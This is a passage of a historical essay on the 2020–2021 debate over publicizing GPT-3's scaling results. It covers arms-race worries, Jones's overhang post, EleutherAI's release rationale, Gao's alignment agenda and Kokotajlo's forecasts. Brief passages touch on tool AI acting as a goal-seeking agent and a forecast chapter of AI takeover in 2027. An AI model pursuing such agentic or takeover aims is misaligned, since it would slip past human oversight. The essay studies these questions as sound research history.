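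The person arguing with Gwern then reread the essay and agreed that parts of it were deliberately offensive. Gwern had claimed that those were among its most effective parts, and his opponent conceded some evidence for this, since the sentence he remembered best from his first reading was in the passage about OpenAI's bet on scaling. The opponent thought the rudeness there was justified because many readers would be undecided and Gwern was not replying to a particular sceptic. So Gwern chose his tone partly to persuade readers, but neither of them suggested that he had safety researchers especially in mind.

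### Rival laboratories and the arms race

Gwern doubted that the essay, or GPT-3 itself, would change what organizations did. He wrote in 2020 that few were likely to modify their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Google had the money, hardware and people to build its own GPT-3, but he thought its researchers lacked belief in scaling. He considered Google Brain too concerned with products. He saw DeepMind as holding a weaker version of the scaling hypothesis, in which researchers must first discover the right algorithm for each function of the brain and only then scale it up. OpenAI could not match DeepMind's resources and was betting that simple methods would be enough if scaled up. He expected OpenAI's competitors to be too set in their ways to try to overtake it until it was too late.

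In October 2020, five months after GPT-3, Gwern noted that still nobody had announced a comparable model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which was older than GPT-3 and, at 17 billion parameters, about a tenth of its size.

Over the longer run he was wrong. In May 2022 he wrote that several organizations had trained their own GPT-3s and that DeepMind and Google Brain were both prioritizing scaling. In an online comment that year he said that he had not really expected otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with what he had written in 2020. In the essay he had asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race in which people would calmly discuss models 100 times larger, and the answer in the 2025 editorial note is "Roughly, yes."

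Gwern's later notes on *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* point to ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, as the trigger, rather than essays. Earlier that year he had predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. He later considered this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT frightened them into doing it. He called this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch shocked the United States into a space race. He thought such moments were impossible to predict, and said that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient web page would be.

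### The secret of the atomic bomb

The essay's section on other laboratories opens with a long quotation from *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener from the early years of the nuclear age. Wiener argued that the most important thing a government can reveal about atomic explosives is that they exist, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer approaches it differently and is already "some 50% of his way" to solving it. The one secret worth keeping was therefore that the bomb was possible, and the United States gave it away by using the bomb. After that, Wiener thought, other countries with good scientists and laboratories would need only a few years to build their own.

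Gwern added emphasis to part of the quotation but did not comment on it. Directly below it he quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that the early successes of neural networks had needed data, computing power and the conviction that the combination would work. Together, the two quotations explain why OpenAI was ahead and suggest that publishing GPT-3 gave away the company's most valuable secret. By the same reasoning, an essay explaining to rivals why they should believe the result might help them further. Readers raised this worry within weeks, in comments on a July 2020 post by the researcher Andy Jones.

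Gwern's two views are consistent if knowing that something is possible helps only those who accept the proof. After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt that an atomic bomb was possible. GPT-3 proved that a much larger language model worked, but people could still doubt that further scaling would lead to AGI, and Gwern expected most of them to do so. The more firmly he expected this, the less reason he had to fear that the essay would start a race, but also the less reason he had to hope that it would redirect anyone, unless safety researchers were easier to persuade than Google's managers.

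Safety researchers may have been easier to influence than large laboratories. An individual can change projects far more readily, and many people in the safety field already took AGI seriously. But the information was more useful to builders. Wiener's scientist gains confidence from learning that his problem has a solution, and a company that reads about GPT-3 learns this about building large models. A safety researcher learns which kind of system she may have to align, which helps her choose a project. She doesn't learn whether anyone can align it, which was the question that divided MIRI and Christiano.

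### What Gwern wrote for people worried about AI risk

Between 2020 and 2022 Gwern often commented on scaling in online forums that safety researchers read regularly. The comment that comes closest to expressing a safety motive dates from the summer of 2020. He wrote that deep learning's progress had been easy to predict for anyone who accepted what had seemed an extreme fringe theory, and asked why nearly everyone else had been wrong. He wanted to know how to avoid spending the next decade being surprised "in potentially very bad ways". That was a natural question for safety researchers, but he was asking how a whole community of experts had misjudged the evidence, and he didn't suggest which alignment problems anyone should work on.

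In an undated footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern advises people who forecast AI risk to focus on the best unpublished system inside the most advanced laboratory, and says that a free service requiring no login is at least two years behind it. This would have helped a safety researcher judge how much time was left, but it is advice about forecasting and applies equally to an investor.

Gwern gave advice about safety only in the appendix, which he wrote in 2022 or later. Some people hoped to avoid the danger by building "tool AI", which would answer questions or model the world without pursuing goals of its own. Gwern argued that a model trained on human writing learns to imitate people who make plans, so it can act like an agent when a user prompts it to.

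Removing human writing from the training data might not help, because treating things as if they had goals is a useful shortcut even when they have none. It is easier to predict a river's course by supposing that it seeks the quickest way down than by calculating the movement of every drop. A network trained on enough different physical systems might learn the same shortcut and later apply it to its own behavior. Gwern conceded that only experiments could show how much data, and what kind, would cause this. He still advised readers to stop assuming that tool AI would reliably stay a tool.

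## July–August 2020: readers weigh the benefits and risks of publicity

In the summer of 2020, people worried about AI risk began to argue openly about whether publicizing scaling was wise. Much of the argument took place in the comments on a 27 July post by Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, on LessWrong, an online forum that many alignment researchers read.

### Jones's overhang

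*Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) defined an overhang as a period when people could already build transformative AI but haven't because nobody has realized it is possible. Jones worried that the world was in one, and that GPT-3 would prompt Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects 100 times larger within months.

His argument was mostly about money. He put the cost of GPT-3 at $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, so any of them could afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger. He thought executives only had to stop regarding language models as speculative research and start asking when one would make a profit.

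Jones also looked for obstacles that money could not quickly remove. By his estimate, training GPT-3 had used about $5 million worth of chips, or 1 per cent of the chipmaker Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. A project 100 times larger would therefore take about a full quarter's supply, and several at once would need more than that. Text was less of a problem, because a model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens and he thought the world's 130 million books held more than that.

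A more serious difficulty was whether the scaling trend would continue. Jones read the scaling laws as breaking down at a training effort of around 10,000 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion calculations per second.) GPT-3 had already used about 3,600, so a model 100 times larger would go far past that point. Jones admitted that he might have misunderstood the paper. Gwern replied that the breaking point was only a vague estimate, somewhere between 10,000 and a million, and that GPT-3 was still on the trend. Jones's forecast depended on Gwern being right, which nobody could check in July 2020.

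Jones was responding to another forum user, who had written that there was at least less chance of a hardware overhang. If developers wait while computers get cheaper, the first serious attempt at scaling may produce a very large jump in abilities, whereas building larger models as soon as they can afford them makes abilities grow in smaller steps and gives people some warning. A reader added that training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer who has just finished training owns enough computers to run the model on a huge scale. The risk of a sudden jump is a reason to want companies to learn about scaling sooner, even if no safety researcher changed projects.

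Jones did not give safety researchers any advice in the post. He made the argument for redirection in the comments below it.

### "A hypothetical kind of AI"

A reader, Ricardo Meneghin, asked why Google had not already trained a model like GPT-3 in private. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design GPT-3 uses, and a company close to AGI would have good reasons to say nothing. Gwern answered that Google Brain and DeepMind did not believe in scaling the way OpenAI did, an explanation he later moved into "The Scaling Hypothesis". Jones then pasted in a comment from the week before in which Gwern had asked why nearly every expert had misjudged deep learning.

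After quoting Gwern, Jones extended the criticism to the safety field. He wrote that much of its research seemed increasingly suited to "a hypothetical kind of AI" rather than the prosaic systems that people were actually building. This remark is Jones's, though it is easy to mistake for Gwern's because it directly follows the quotation. It appears in *All of Andy Jones's Comments + Replies*, the forum's list of what Jones wrote there.

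Jones said it was hard for him to complain too loudly, because "AI anxiety" first appeared in his own diary on 3 June 2020, beside a link to Gwern's May newsletter. He also compared his complaint to the peso problem in finance. Investors who expected Mexico to devalue its currency looked foolish until it did, although the danger was real throughout. Similarly, many safety researchers had prepared for a worst case in which a harmless-looking program improves itself into something dangerous, and the arrival of GPT-3 did not prove they had been wrong to prepare. Jones thought people were fairly lucky that the warning had come from a language model, though he said this did not help him sleep.

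Jones did not say which projects he had in mind. If he meant abstract theory, his remark does not describe the whole field well, because agent foundations was already a minority interest by 2019. It fits better if he meant that hardly anyone was studying large language models. Many researchers used game-playing agents, which were real systems but not the kind that had alarmed him. Jones also did not say that he published the post to change what safety researchers did.

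One reader asked whether a tiny safety organization that worked in about 2010 on aligning scaled-up versions of that year's best AI designs would have achieved more than MIRI did. The reader expected that much of its technical work would have succeeded at first and then led nowhere. But the reader thought early, concrete results might have attracted talent, respect and money, which the organization could have used to work on deep learning once it began to outperform other approaches.

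The reader could also imagine it going badly. A commitment to the methods of 2010 might have made the group a laughingstock by 2015 and discredited the field. The group might have been too set in its ways to change course, while using up support that other safety researchers needed. It might have stated the underlying problems less clearly, so that newcomers worked on the wrong ones.

The worst possibility the reader raised was a takeover by outsiders, as in nanotechnology. Eric Drexler founded that field, but once a lot of federal money became available, academics and industry representatives pushed him out and spent the money on ordinary materials science under the name of nanotechnology. The same could happen to a safety field that becomes fashionable before its purpose is clear. The risk would come from the success that supporters of redirection hoped for.

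Another reader thought such a group could at least have built datasets and public rankings, which often stay useful after the methods first tested on them are obsolete. Nearly every alignment proposal requires a system to predict what people want, yet this reader had found only two datasets for that purpose. The reader later added that researchers had just released something similar.

The thought experiment shows how much the case for redirection depends on timing. In 2010 neural networks were not the leading method for most tasks, and a group working on the methods that were would have had to start again within a few years. Jones was in effect betting that GPT-3's design would last longer. It did, and later large language models kept both the transformer and the training on predicting text. But in July 2020, someone who gave that outcome a 30 per cent chance could reasonably have expected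 that much of the new work would have to be redone, like the imaginary group's.

Another commenter listed reasons why a researcher might sensibly stay with other work. Jones answered with the joke about a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He said he could never decide whether the moral was to search under the light or in the dark, and someone replied that it was to build better lights.

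### Was Gwern helping OpenAI's competitors?

A user called DragonGod thanked Gwern for his comment about rival laboratories and promised to share it on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, and on a Reddit forum. Another reader doubted that sharing it was a good idea, writing that OpenAI was more altruistic than a typical AI research group and that Gwern's comment was "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with them."

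There was some basis for this. Gwern had argued that OpenAI's rivals lacked only conviction. When someone else in the thread could not see what Google would do with GPT-3, he answered that it could summarize web pages and advertisements for Google's search and advertising systems, and that this ought to be worth billions at Google's scale. An executive could have used that answer to make a business case.

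The objection applied at least as well to Jones. A reader had suggested to him that the chance that Google was right not to build such a model for the next five years was above 30 per cent. Jones agreed that it was at least 30 per cent, but thought a company would be mad not to spend a billion dollars on the remaining 70 per cent when the prize was a trillion-dollar technology.

Jones replied to the objection by saying that an executive could easily think to ask why a competitor had something important that his own company lacked. He said he would be very surprised if the leaders of Google Brain and DeepMind were not already fighting about it. He found it stranger that OpenAI had released an API, a service that lets outside programmers use GPT-3 in their own software, because this showed everyone the evidence and gave rivals months of warning. He guessed that OpenAI might not have expected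 so much excitement, might simply have thought the release was cool, or might have wanted to show investors how it would earn money.

Another reader answered that people may not act on an idea even when it is easy to think of. The reader noted that any car executive in the previous 15 years could have concluded that the future was electric, yet the traditional carmakers had been slow to change. A reply from a reader agreed, adding that this future had always seemed far enough away for carmakers to make do with a small research programme.

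The comparison with cars weakens Jones's reply but does not clearly support the objection. If executives ignore obvious opportunities, they were probably not about to copy GPT-3 on their own, so a persuasive essay had more room to make a difference. But they may ignore an essay too. Its likely effect depends on whether the companies lacked information or the will to act. Gwern thought they lacked the will, which a forum comment can do little to change. OpenAI's API was much stronger evidence than anything he or Jones could write, since anyone with access could try it.

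By then the comment was already hard to contain. DragonGod reported that the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen had shared it on Twitter, where it had 126 likes and 29 retweets. On 28 July Slashdot, a news site for a general technical audience, carried the opening of Jones's *Are We in an AI Overhang?*

The race that Jones feared did not start within months. About nine months after the post, a reader noted that no public project had come near 100 times GPT-3's compute. Google had announced a model with many more parameters, but it used only some of them for each token, so its parameter count is not comparable to GPT-3's. Jones agreed that events had fallen well short of his fears, called his post "pretty 'shrill'", and regretted not making more specific predictions. He still thought companies could afford vastly larger projects, but convincing the people who controlled the budgets was apparently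 much harder than he had supposed. He was "not unhappy about this."

### Why LessWrong featured the post

Oliver Habryka, who helped run LessWrong, chose to feature Jones's post, so the site sent it to more readers. He had hesitated because spreading the idea of an overhang might encourage AI companies to scale up drastically without concern for safety. After thinking it over and talking to other people, he decided that the post added little risk. Jones asked what had convinced him.

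Habryka answered that open conversation about an overhang was valuable, and that if there was one, it would make things go better by helping people coordinate. His impression was that the view was already reasonably common among people in machine learning, so slightly reducing the number who held it would make little difference. A good written summary, however, could create common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose two laboratories would each slow down if they were sure that the other took the danger equally seriously. If both worry only in private, neither can be sure of the other. An article that each knows the other has read would at least give them a starting point for coordinating.

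He also thought that Jones paid more attention to safety than most people who wrote on the subject, and that the next person to write such a post would probably pay less. Finally, featuring the post mostly sent it to people already concerned about safety. It had done well on Hacker News and elsewhere, so any harm from publication had already happened. Holding it back would have needlessly hindered the people most worried about safety, whose work it seemed relevant to.

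The point about who receives a featured post is the strongest of these, but it justifies only what Habryka did, not Jones publishing in the first place or DragonGod posting Gwern's comment on Hacker News. Publicity aimed at one group brings most of the benefit of redirection with much less of the risk, and a moderator can target a group in a way that the writer of a public web page can't.

Habryka's claim that belief in scaling was already common is less secure. Gwern had just argued the opposite about the two laboratories that mattered most. Both could be right if many researchers believed in scaling but the people who set budgets did not. In that case, the publicity may still have been news to the people who could start a race. Jones later said he had thought his strong reaction to GPT-3 was close to average when it was an outlier, which is some evidence against Habryka's impression.

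The post is mostly an estimate of what large companies could afford, and safety is not a major focus outside the comments. Jones wrote that he was worried, but he did not explain what could go wrong or what anyone should do about it.

Habryka's reasons are good evidence of how one influential person weighed publicity at the time. He mentioned coordination and usefulness to safety work, but he did not say that researchers were working on the wrong kind of AI or that the post should redirect them. Jones had made the first claim, but not as a reason for publishing. Nobody in this discussion argued that people should publicize scaling because it would redirect the safety field.

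### Shimi's question about OpenAI

In August 2020 Adam Shimi, who wrote about AI alignment, asked whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Friends interested in AI safety had been asking him this because OpenAI had built GPT-3 and was investing so much in making AI more capable. He wondered whether the AI safety community had failed to debate the question.

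Part of this debate had already taken place. Ben Hoffman's blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, written about three years earlier, began with the people who first warned about superintelligent AI, who had called for work on aligning AI with human goals before anyone rushed to make it more powerful. Hoffman concluded that if anything could be done about the danger at that point, OpenAI was making it worse.

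Shimi first asked whether OpenAI was increasing the risk, then reworded the question so that it assumed good intentions and concerned only consequences. He also had to choose what to compare OpenAI with. Vaniver, a user who had once worked at MIRI, showed why this choice mattered by asking the same question about MIRI. The comparison could be with a world in which all of MIRI's employees vanish, one in which the organization dissolves and they find jobs elsewhere, or one in which another organization absorbs it, and each might give a different answer. Shimi settled on a world in which OpenAI did not exist but its researchers did.

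Vaniver thought the question was hard to discuss in public. People speak both to work out what is true and to get others to act, and the two aims interfere with each other. Someone who believes OpenAI is dangerous may choose the words most likely to change its behavior over the words that would settle the question fastest. The people who know most are also closest to the company and have the most reason to be careful about what they reveal. Anyone writing about scaling who hopes to influence researchers without influencing companies faces the same conflict.

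One person who answered expected OpenAI's overall effect to be negative because it seemed to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible, by a different route from DeepMind's, and so might make AGI arrive sooner. This person knew of arguments that an earlier arrival could be better but did not find them convincing. Points in OpenAI's favor were its caution about releasing models and its support for safety researchers, including Christiano, who probably had more money and engineering help there than they would have had elsewhere. Vaniver thought people who took safety seriously should consider working at OpenAI, particularly on teams that were clearly reducing the risk.

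That month, Gwern and a reader also discussed how much longer scaling would take without OpenAI. The reader thought other companies would reach the same place at most a handful of years later. The reader said Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG mainly to test some software. Even without a theory of intelligence, such companies used larger models because they worked better, and would scale up one research paper at a time.

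Gwern replied that a few years decided who got there first. He argued that such progress requires the product of resources and fanaticism to reach a certain level, so people with little conviction wait until the cost is tiny. His example was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Many companies could have built something like it years earlier, but nobody did until a researcher could buy the hardware for about $1,000. Legg had long projected AGI for around 2028, and for anyone with timelines like that, a few years were a large part of the time left.

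The reader accepted this but doubted that the gap was large enough to matter much for alignment research, and would rather OpenAI reached AGI in 2024 than someone else in 2026. On that view, who builds AGI matters more than two extra years of safety work, though two years is a lot of work for a small field.

### Ten researchers against 37 days

None of these people calculated how much delay would be worth giving up for redirection. The figures in the example below are invented.

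Suppose an essay persuades ten safety researchers to move to prosaic alignment one year earlier than they otherwise would have, so the field gains 10 researcher-years of prosaic work. Suppose the essay also encourages developers, so that AGI arrives D days sooner. A field of 100 researchers then loses 100 × D/365 researcher-years of work it would have done before AGI. This loss equals the gain when D = 36.5, so the field loses more work than it gains if the essay brings AGI forward by more than about 37 days.

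With a field of 1,000 people, the same ten researchers make up for less than four lost days. The break-even number of days is 365 times the researcher-years gained, divided by the size of the field. The lost days come at the end, so the relevant size is the number of people working on safety just before AGI arrives. By one count, the field already had about 400 people in 2022.

| Size of the field when AGI arrives | 10 researchers move a year earlier | The same, if their old work was half as useful as the new | 50 researchers move a year earlier |
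|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 days | 18 days | 183 days |
| 400 | 9 days | 5 days | 46 days |
| 1,000 | 4 days | 2 days | 18 days |

An essay could reach these limits even with a small or uncertain effect on developers. A 10 per cent chance of bringing AGI forward by a year is an average advance of 36.5 days. For a field of 1,000, a 1 per cent chance of a year's advance is enough to cancel the benefit.

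Publicity looks better if the researchers would otherwise have moved much later. Ten people who move ten years earlier add 100 researcher-years, which raises the break-even for a field of 100 to a full year. Early movers may also draw in others by showing which experiments are possible or by training newcomers. But researchers working just before AGI can study systems close to the final one. If that makes an hour of their work worth three times as much as an hour now, the break-even in the first example falls from 37 days to 12. Christiano had allowed for a gain of about this size.

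The calculation leaves out racing, which could do harm even if AGI arrived on the same date. Suppose OpenAI would have been two years ahead of everyone else, and an essay helps a rival cut the lead to six months. OpenAI may still finish on the same date, which would make D zero. But it could have spent part of a two-year lead on testing and alignment, and a six-month lead leaves much less time for that. This was Christiano's worry about developers who ignore safety limits. The count of researcher-years also leaves out any benefit from avoiding an overhang. If earlier scaling produced a more gradual series of models, safety researchers might learn more in each remaining year, which could make up for having fewer years.

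It also treats every researcher-year as equal. An experienced theorist who moves to language models may spend the first year learning how to train them, and a beginner may have more energy than skill. Some prosaic work also helps developers. A method that makes a language model do what its user wants makes the model easier to sell, so moving researchers to prosaic work could shorten the time available. But in a field this small, a few very good researchers who start early could be worth more than many who arrive later.

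The example assumes that the essay caused both effects, but either could be zero. GPT-3 and the API were public, so some researchers would have moved and some companies would have scaled up regardless of what Gwern or Jones wrote. At least one case of the benefit is well documented, since Jones recorded his alarm with a link to Gwern's newsletter and later turned his career toward safety. He also said he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on safety after GPT-3. Nobody in the discussion cited a comparable account from an executive at Google or Facebook, but executives have much less reason to publish one, so the harm would be harder to trace even if it was larger.

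## 2021: EleutherAI and other writers who gave safety as a reason for openness

A year after GPT-3, some people said they were being open about large language models for the sake of alignment research. The most explicit were members of EleutherAI, a volunteer group on Discord that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started in July 2020 for people who wanted to build a model like GPT-3 and give it away. In 2019 Leahy had held back his own replica of GPT-2 after people from MIRI persuaded him that publishing it would set a bad precedent. This time he and his colleagues published their models. By the summer of 2021 the largest, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

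### EleutherAI's three premises

EleutherAI explained its reasons in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, a blog post from about the beginning of June 2021. InfoQ (2021), a news site for software developers, attributed the post to Leahy, though he wrote it in the group's name. The group said it was "quite certain" that building and releasing such a model was good for society on balance, because it would allow more safety research.

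EleutherAI started from the premise that some important safety research requires access to a large trained model. It took very seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI would be a scaled-up transformer with no radically new design ideas. If so, researchers could start studying smaller models of the same kind before the dangerous one existed. Interpretability researchers need a model's parameters, but a service like OpenAI's API returns only text. Some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, also become noticeable only in larger models. EleutherAI wanted people without much money to be able to do this research, and planned to do some of it too.

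The members had to show that release was safe as well as useful. They pointed out that GPT-3 already existed and had not led to a takeover by a malicious AGI, so they were confident that models of its size could not end the world. This is reasonable evidence about takeover but weaker evidence about misuse, because OpenAI could cut off an API customer who abused GPT-3, while nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

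They conceded that the argument has a limit. They would not release a model with one quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might be able to do. Such a model would be about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and they did not say at what size between the two they would stop releasing models.

The next premise was that others would build such models anyway. EleutherAI said that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed how simple the method was. Wiener had made the same point about the atomic bomb. OpenAI itself had estimated that it would have at most about a six-month lead over anyone copying it. EleutherAI listed six other large models and added that if volunteers could build one in their free time on donated computers, almost anyone could.

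They also argued that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would do more than 99 per cent of the harm. They reasoned that well-funded actors could train their own models, so withholding one would mostly hinder honest researchers. This argument works if the most dangerous people are also well funded, as a government running a propaganda campaign would be. It works less well for a fraudster who could never afford to train a model but can download one for free.

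The list of rival models only partly supports the premise. Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG were older than GPT-3 and much smaller. The Chinese and Korean models appeared in the spring of 2021, almost a year after GPT-3, a longer lead than OpenAI had expected. EleutherAI's next model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in early 2022 and had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. So volunteers could build large models, but after more than a year and a half they had not matched GPT-3.

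*Publication decisions for large language models*, a later analysis on the EA Forum, estimates that EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner (range one to six months) if OpenAI had already published the code for training GPT-3. Meta, which built a model of GPT-3's size, would have saved about two weeks (range one to six weeks). The ranges are wide and the estimates are one person's judgment, but they fit EleutherAI's view that secrecy hardly delays a rich company and delays a small group much more. They don't cover how long either would have waited to begin if OpenAI had kept the result itself secret.

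EleutherAI's remaining premise was that language models were just the latest tool for propaganda and fake text, since people could already attack the public's ability to tell what is true with cheap troll farms and social media algorithms. The members compared the models to Photoshop, which society had dealt with without banning it. They thought a company that put its model behind a paid API and called this a contribution to safety was engaging in security theatre, and that it would be better to study the attacks and develop defenses. The flaw in this argument is that a free model makes attacks cheaper, even if they were already possible. So far, though, events have supported EleutherAI more than its critics on this point. In a 2021 story about the future, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted a surge of AI propaganda by the middle of the decade, and this was one of the few things he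 got wrong.

Leahy gave much the same reasons in an interview for VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, around the start of 2021. He said cheap, convincing digital text would arrive whether or not EleutherAI released anything. He said EleutherAI would have the most influence by letting people with few resources, especially academics, study these models, and by doing its own safety research.

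Safety is less prominent in a later account. In a written statement for the US Senate, Stella Biderman, a leading member of the group, said the founders had felt that withholding GPT-3 stifled innovation, specifically research on the technology's capabilities, limitations and biases. Such research includes some safety work, but also much else. Both accounts could be accurate, since volunteers join a project for different reasons, but the 2021 post is better evidence of what the group said at the time.

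### Releasing a model and announcing that scaling works

EleutherAI argued for releasing models, which is different from publicizing scaling. A released model changes what people can do, whatever they believe about future AI, whereas an essay such as Gwern's changes their beliefs. A company that has read about GPT-3 gains little more from a free copy of a smaller model, but a university safety researcher who knows from the news that such models exist still needs the parameters to look inside one.

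The earlier example based on Christiano's figures shows how a release could redirect her. With a model to study, she should switch to prosaic alignment if she puts the chance that AGI will be both soon and prosaic above about 9 per cent. If an hour of prosaic work achieves only half as much without a model, that threshold rises to about 17 per cent. So if her estimate is 12 per cent, a release gives her a reason to switch even though her views about AI haven't changed. The halving is an invented figure, and the real loss might be nearly total for someone studying the internal workings of large models.

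EleutherAI's reasoning counts against the announcement. If more than 99 per cent of the damage came from showing that GPT-3 was possible, then the announcement did far more harm than the release. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, supports part of this. It describes scaling-law results as a major driver of the surge in research and investment in language models. Those results come from papers like the one by Kaplan and colleagues, which laboratories could act on directly, so the survey is only indirect evidence about essays. But anyone who used EleutherAI's case to defend publicity would need a different argument about the harm. The available one, which Gao used, was that the paper was already public.

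### What Gao told alignment researchers

Leo Gao (2021) published *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum on 2 June. He said people at EleutherAI knew a lot about scaling that other alignment researchers might not, and should try to share it. He also wanted to suggest research topics. He had considered whether the post might be an information hazard and decided "that ship sailed" when the GPT-3 paper appeared, since companies were already competing to build larger models.

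Gao began with an argument much like Gwern's, that with enough varied text, it becomes easier for a network to represent the world than to memorize patterns among words. For example, if a network trained on Wikipedia articles must also learn from millions of tweets, the word patterns it learned from the articles would help little, but a representation of how people think could be used for both.

Gao thought this mattered for safety too, because some alignment proposals depend on finding human concepts inside a network. A network that gave the same answers without those concepts would be just as useful commercially but much harder to align and more likely to fail when the world changed.

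He then described two ways scaling might end. In a "weak capabilities" scenario, progress slows before the network learns to reason. Because better logic reduces the loss so little, a network might use up its capacity on the names of towns and never learn to reason. Gao wrote that such models would not become dangerous and so would not need aligning.

In a "strong capabilities" scenario, the loss would keep falling along the trend until only the unpredictable part of human writing was left. Reasoning would improve slowly while easy things to memorize remained, then quickly once they ran out. The loss curve might not show this change, so people would underestimate the models until shortly before they became powerful. Gao thought there was a fairly good chance of this within a few more factors of ten in size. He expected that people who had not planned for it would probably fail, and that those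 who had planned might fail too.

His advice was to prepare for the strong scenario, since the weak one needed no preparation. He listed approaches to try:

- look for a representation of human values inside a language model and use it to guide another system, beginning with the insides of GPT-2 and GPT-3 (he gave this about a 10 per cent chance of working);
- get a model to imitate people reliably, since people are at least closer to being aligned than most possible AI systems;
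- use language models in iterated amplification or debate, starting with a toy task;
- build a system that only answers questions, perhaps one trained only on scientific text so that it learns less about people.

Gao hoped that a weakly aligned system built in one of these ways could help researchers align stronger systems. He called amplification the most established approach, but he thought the question-answering system was the most likely outcome by default because GPT-3 already behaved a bit like one.

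This is the closest anyone in the debate came to publicizing scaling to redirect the safety field. Gao told alignment researchers why scaled-up language models might be the first transformative AI, and ended by hoping that people would apply existing prosaic methods to them. He predicted that experiments would probably prove him wrong within a year. He did not criticize agent foundations or ask anyone at MIRI to stop. Most of his suggestions would have been easiest for people already doing prosaic work, who needed only to change the system they studied.

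### Kokotajlo's reasons

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the alignment community's best-known forecasts of 2021. He worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how advanced technology could cause suffering on a vast scale, and he expected advanced AI much sooner than most others in the field. The reasons he gave for writing them were about forecasting, though someone in his position might well have hoped to change what safety researchers did.

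In March 2021 Kokotajlo, in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, asked readers to imagine that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) He described five projects that people could have tried by 2020, such as a game-playing agent with a network the size of a human brain, or a simulated world in which intelligent creatures evolve. He gave a 90 per cent chance that at least one would produce transformative AI, or 99 per cent if he ignored other people's disagreement.

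Kokotajlo wanted to turn a vague dispute over whether more computing power was enough for transformative AI into a question with a numerical answer. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had built a forecasting model whose best guess corresponded to about 50 per cent. By Kokotajlo's estimate, somebody who answered 80 per cent should expect transformative AI about ten years earlier than she did, around 2040 instead of 2050. He hoped the post would focus the discussion of timelines and invited people with long timelines to explain what he was missing. He later said he had written it because "a trillion" meant nothing to him as a number, and he wanted to show what it would look like in practice. He didn't mention changing anyone's research.

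His story *What 2026 looks like* appeared in August 2021. He wrote it for a workshop he ran with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, and imagined each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn, treating the previous year as settled. He said that writing a concrete example can show that something is less plausible than it seemed, that people usually discussed the future too abstractly, and that most stories begin with an ending and work backwards. He also said that readers had found Christiano's stories about AI disasters helpful. He hoped others would write such stories because his employer wanted a collection for discussions of strategy. Those discussions could change research priorities, but he did not say which direction he favored.

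Kokotajlo's story does include something like redirection. In its version of 2023, nearly half of the people worried about AI risk expect a point of no return by 2030, having changed their minds partly because of arguments going around and partly because of the new models and the uncanny experience of talking to them. They start a big project to build an AI that can automate interpretability. So in 2021 he was forecasting that both arguments and products would change the field, not stating an aim to change it.

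Kokotajlo's later comments suggest that the story affected its readers' timelines less than it might have. His own median was about 2029 when he wrote it. He left out an unfinished chapter in which AI systems took over in 2027, because he found it hard to write. He later complained that many readers who expected transformative AI to be more than 20 years away thought the story was about right and didn't notice where it was heading.

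Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) judged that Kokotajlo had got nearly everything right, apart from details such as the date of American chip export controls and the propaganda that never arrived. Even an accurate forecast may not persuade people whose views it contradicts, if they can read it without seeing what it implies. Kokotajlo's memory is another problem. Years later, he first told the writer Jasmine Sun that the workshop took place two years before the story, then corrected himself. The reasons he listed in 2021 are more reliable than anything he could reconstruct afterwards.

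### What if scaling had disappointed?

All these people thought scaling might well lead to transformative AI. nostalgebraist (2021), the blogger who had called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2", argued that it probably wouldn't in any way that would matter soon. He drafted *larger language models may disappoint you* in July 2021 and published it unfinished in November, when he no longer agreed with all of it.

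He accepted much of Gwern's case, including the claim that perfect prediction would require a large share of all human abilities, and thought developers might be able to keep reducing the loss indefinitely. But he rejected the claim that models were getting smarter fast enough to matter. The trend was important if a noticeable gain in intelligence took one tenfold increase in compute, but not if it took a hundred in a row, which nobody would ever achieve. The main evidence for rapid gains was that GPT-3 seemed much smarter than GPT-2, and he doubted that it was.

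One reason was how people tested the models. When a user types a question, the most likely continuation is not always the right answer. A larger model may score better because it is better at working out what the user wants, even if it is no better at the task. OpenAI had compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large on most of the tasks. Either the tests failed to measure most of GPT-3's ability, or 500 times as many parameters had added very little.

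nostalgebraist also cited experiments by another blogger, janus, on translation from French. OpenAI had presented GPT-3's improvement with examples as a kind of learning. janus found that with no examples the model often failed to attempt a translation at all, so the examples mainly made clear that the user wanted one.

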